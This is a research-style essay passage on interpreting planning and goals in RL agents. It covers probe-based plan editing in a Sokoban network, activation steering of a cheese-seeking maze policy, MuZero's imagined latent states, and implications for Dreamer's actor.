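Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a similar agent to predict, for each square, how the agent would next enter it and which way a box would next leave it. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the network often replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to stand still for its first five steps, the decoded plan came to match its later behaviour more closely. Probes that read only the picture of the board did far worse, so the probes weren't computing the plans themselves.

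The researchers then edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% for random patterns of a similar size. It pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

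Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent also solved the level, so successful edits changed its route but not its goal. The 2024 experiments also suggest that the goal survives editing. The agent followed an edited plan while the editing continued, but in most cases it worked out a better plan once the editing stopped. Edits also mostly failed to make it push a box somewhere the box would obviously get stuck, so something outside the edited plan was still steering the agent towards solving the level.

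The 2025 work by Taufeeque and colleagues explains much of how the network builds a plan:

1. Some weights detect boxes and targets in the picture and start short path segments beside them.
2. Other weights extend each segment, one square at a time.
3. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two paths leave the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

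They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels carry parts of the plan. Clearing what those channels had stored from the previous step cut the number of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Four more networks, trained separately, developed similar structures.

On this evidence they call the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a network that has learned to do its own search, and argue that its learned objective differs from its training reward. In their test, a box could reach the target by a 13-square route or a 7-square route. They filled in the network's memory so that each route was two squares short of connecting, and the network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two, it chose the shorter one.

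The reward is higher for the short route, because six extra pushes lower it by 0.6. The network normally takes short routes too, but only because short paths usually connect first in its computation, not because it scores routes by counting steps.

It is debatable whether this amounts to an explicit objective. The 2024 paper, which shares several authors with the later work, reported with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The later argument treats the strength of a path's activations as the path's value. That strength decides between paths, but it mostly reflects how well a path has connected, which is a narrower measure than how good the outcome would be.

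The best candidate for a goal in the network is probably in the weights that start paths at target squares. The targets come from the picture at every step. Of the edits in the table, changing the next target was the most similar to changing the destination, and it had the least effect. A more direct test would be to mark an empty square as a target inside the network and see whether the agent pushes a box there.

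### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) came closer to editing a destination. They studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

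About halfway through the network, the researchers found a layer with 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. In eleven of these channels, the activations followed the position of the cheese. To check that the network used these eleven channels, the team replaced their activations with ones from another maze. The network's preferred move at a fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

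They then set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to a large positive value. The agent often walked to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. This fits a destination variable better than a set of stored responses, because getting there took different moves in each maze.

The control was far from complete. The researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the typical probability of each correct move along the direct path. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.647 per move, an agent would follow a ten-move path without a detour only 1.3% of the time, although the average combines squares that were easy to target with squares that were hard. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must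 have other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits also worked best near the usual route to the top-right corner. The network seems to combine a movable destination with a fixed tendency to go to that corner, where the cheese used to be.

The single-activation edit has the same ambiguity as the reward edit in the corridor. It may have changed only where the network registers cheese, in which case the agent pursued cheese as before and had false information about its location. Another of the team's experiments supports this reading. They subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Removing this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, often as if it couldn't see any. Adding it had no effect, whereas we might expect a stronger pursuit of cheese if the vector carried the network's motivation.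 (The pursuit could also have been at its maximum already.)

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, extends this work to a game with several things to collect. The agent learned to pick up a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where it could go straight to any key, it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time.

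This may only look like a switch between goals. Activations in that layer normally rise as the agent collects things, so raising them may make the network act as though it already had the blue key. The thesis summary also warns that the shift may not work through the network's normal way of choosing a target, and that it's hard to predict which shift will lead to which object. The shift therefore only partly meets the redirection criterion.

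### MuZero's imagined states

We already know that MuZero's heads predict reward and value, which seems to make them easier to interpret than a policy network's hidden layers, but it can be hard to tell what those predictions are about. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents on Mountain Car with latent states of only four or eight numbers, few enough to plot. They traced the same sequence of actions twice, first by encoding the real observation at every step, then by encoding only the first observation and using the world model to predict the later latent states. The two paths should represent the same trajectory, but they ended up in different regions of the latent space.

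MuZero's training has no term that makes an imagined state match the encoding of the real state it stands for. The heads only have to give the right outputs for both, so the same car position can have two quite different codes.

The imagined states still contained useful information. In a "blindfold" test, the agents saw real observations only at fixed intervals and otherwise acted on imagined states. All of them kept solving the task with one observation every ten steps. One agent, trained with an added penalty that pulled imagined states towards encoded ones, kept solving it with up to 200 steps between observations. These results come from single runs on a simple task, and larger agents could behave differently.

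The mismatch matters when inferring MuZero's goal from its heads. In each search, only the root comes from a real observation and every other state is imagined, so a map of the value head's outputs at real positions could miss the values that the search compares. If someone retrained the value head to give low values to encoded states near T1, it might still give high values to the imagined versions of the same cells. Even the simple reward edit in the corridor assumes that we can tell which imagined states represent T1. MuZero has no decoder to turn an imagined state back into a picture, although de Vries and colleagues also tested a version with one.

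This is less of a problem for the first three versions of Dreamer. Their training penalizes differences between the latent state the world model predicts and the one it computes after receiving the next observation, and their decoder can show what an imagined state represents.

### What carries over to Dreamer's actor

The Sokoban and maze networks take a picture as input and have to compute everything else from it. Dreamer's actor, in versions 1 to 3, takes a latent state that the world model has already computed, and the reward head and critic use the same state. The difference between decodable and used information therefore matters even more for Dreamer. Predicted reward is decodable from the actor's input, because the reward head decodes it, so finding it there with a probe would not show what the actor does with it.

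The latent state may not contain the reward that matters, either. In the middle of the corridor, for example, the reward at T1 is still several moves away, and predicting it depends on the reward head's weights, which the actor can't access. DreamerV3's latent state may carry some information about long-run value, since the critic's replay loss helps shape that state. But an actor that goes left from the middle could be relying entirely on what training stored in its weights.

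Researchers could test whether the actor uses predicted reward by looking for a change to the latent state that alters the reward head's output but not the decoder's picture. If the actor's choice changed to match the new predicted reward, that would be evidence that the actor uses it. If the picture changed too, the actor might only be responding to a different apparent location.

Changing the latent state can change a frozen actor's behaviour. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the latent state that DreamerV3's actor receives before each action, without changing any weights. The method imagines a few short futures, measures the world model's uncertainty about them, and shifts the present state to reduce that uncertainty. This improved both the reconstructed images and the scores in 3D navigation tasks, most of all for agents with less training.

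The method doesn't use predicted reward, so the simplest explanation is that the agent got a better idea of where it was. That would be a corrected belief, like the edits to the cheese channels. But Benfeghoul and colleagues also let the adjustment account for how the actor would respond, so part of the improvement may come from steering the actor towards more predictable futures.

The Sokoban findings carry over least well. The Sokoban network has a memory laid out like the board and updates it several times before each move, whereas DreamerV3's actor is a feed-forward network that processes a list of numbers once. The agent's memory is in the world model, so a plan that develops over several moves would have no obvious place in the actor.

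Memory isn't essential for planning. The 2024 Sokoban study also trained a network with no memory, and a probe could decode its future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%. The network built its plan layer by layer, starting afresh at each move. But this network was deep and worked on a map of the board, which the actor does not have. Dreamer 4's policy head sits on a large transformer, which leaves more room for such computation.

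The training tasks also matter. The Sokoban agents trained on 900,000 levels, too many for them to learn a separate response to each, and Hubinger and colleagues expect internal search in that situation. A Dreamer actor that only sees one corridor would gain almost nothing from internal search.

A network needs an internal variable only for something that varies. In the maze experiments, the position of the cheese varied during training, and the network developed channels for it. Cheese was always worth reaching, so the network could build that into its weights. An actor trained on one fixed reward likewise needs no variable for which outcome to pursue. Dreamer 4's task label changes, however, so its policy head has to respond to which task it is doing. The maze results therefore suggest that, of the Dreamer policies, Dreamer 4's is the most likely to have a goal that someone could find and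 edit separately from its beliefs.
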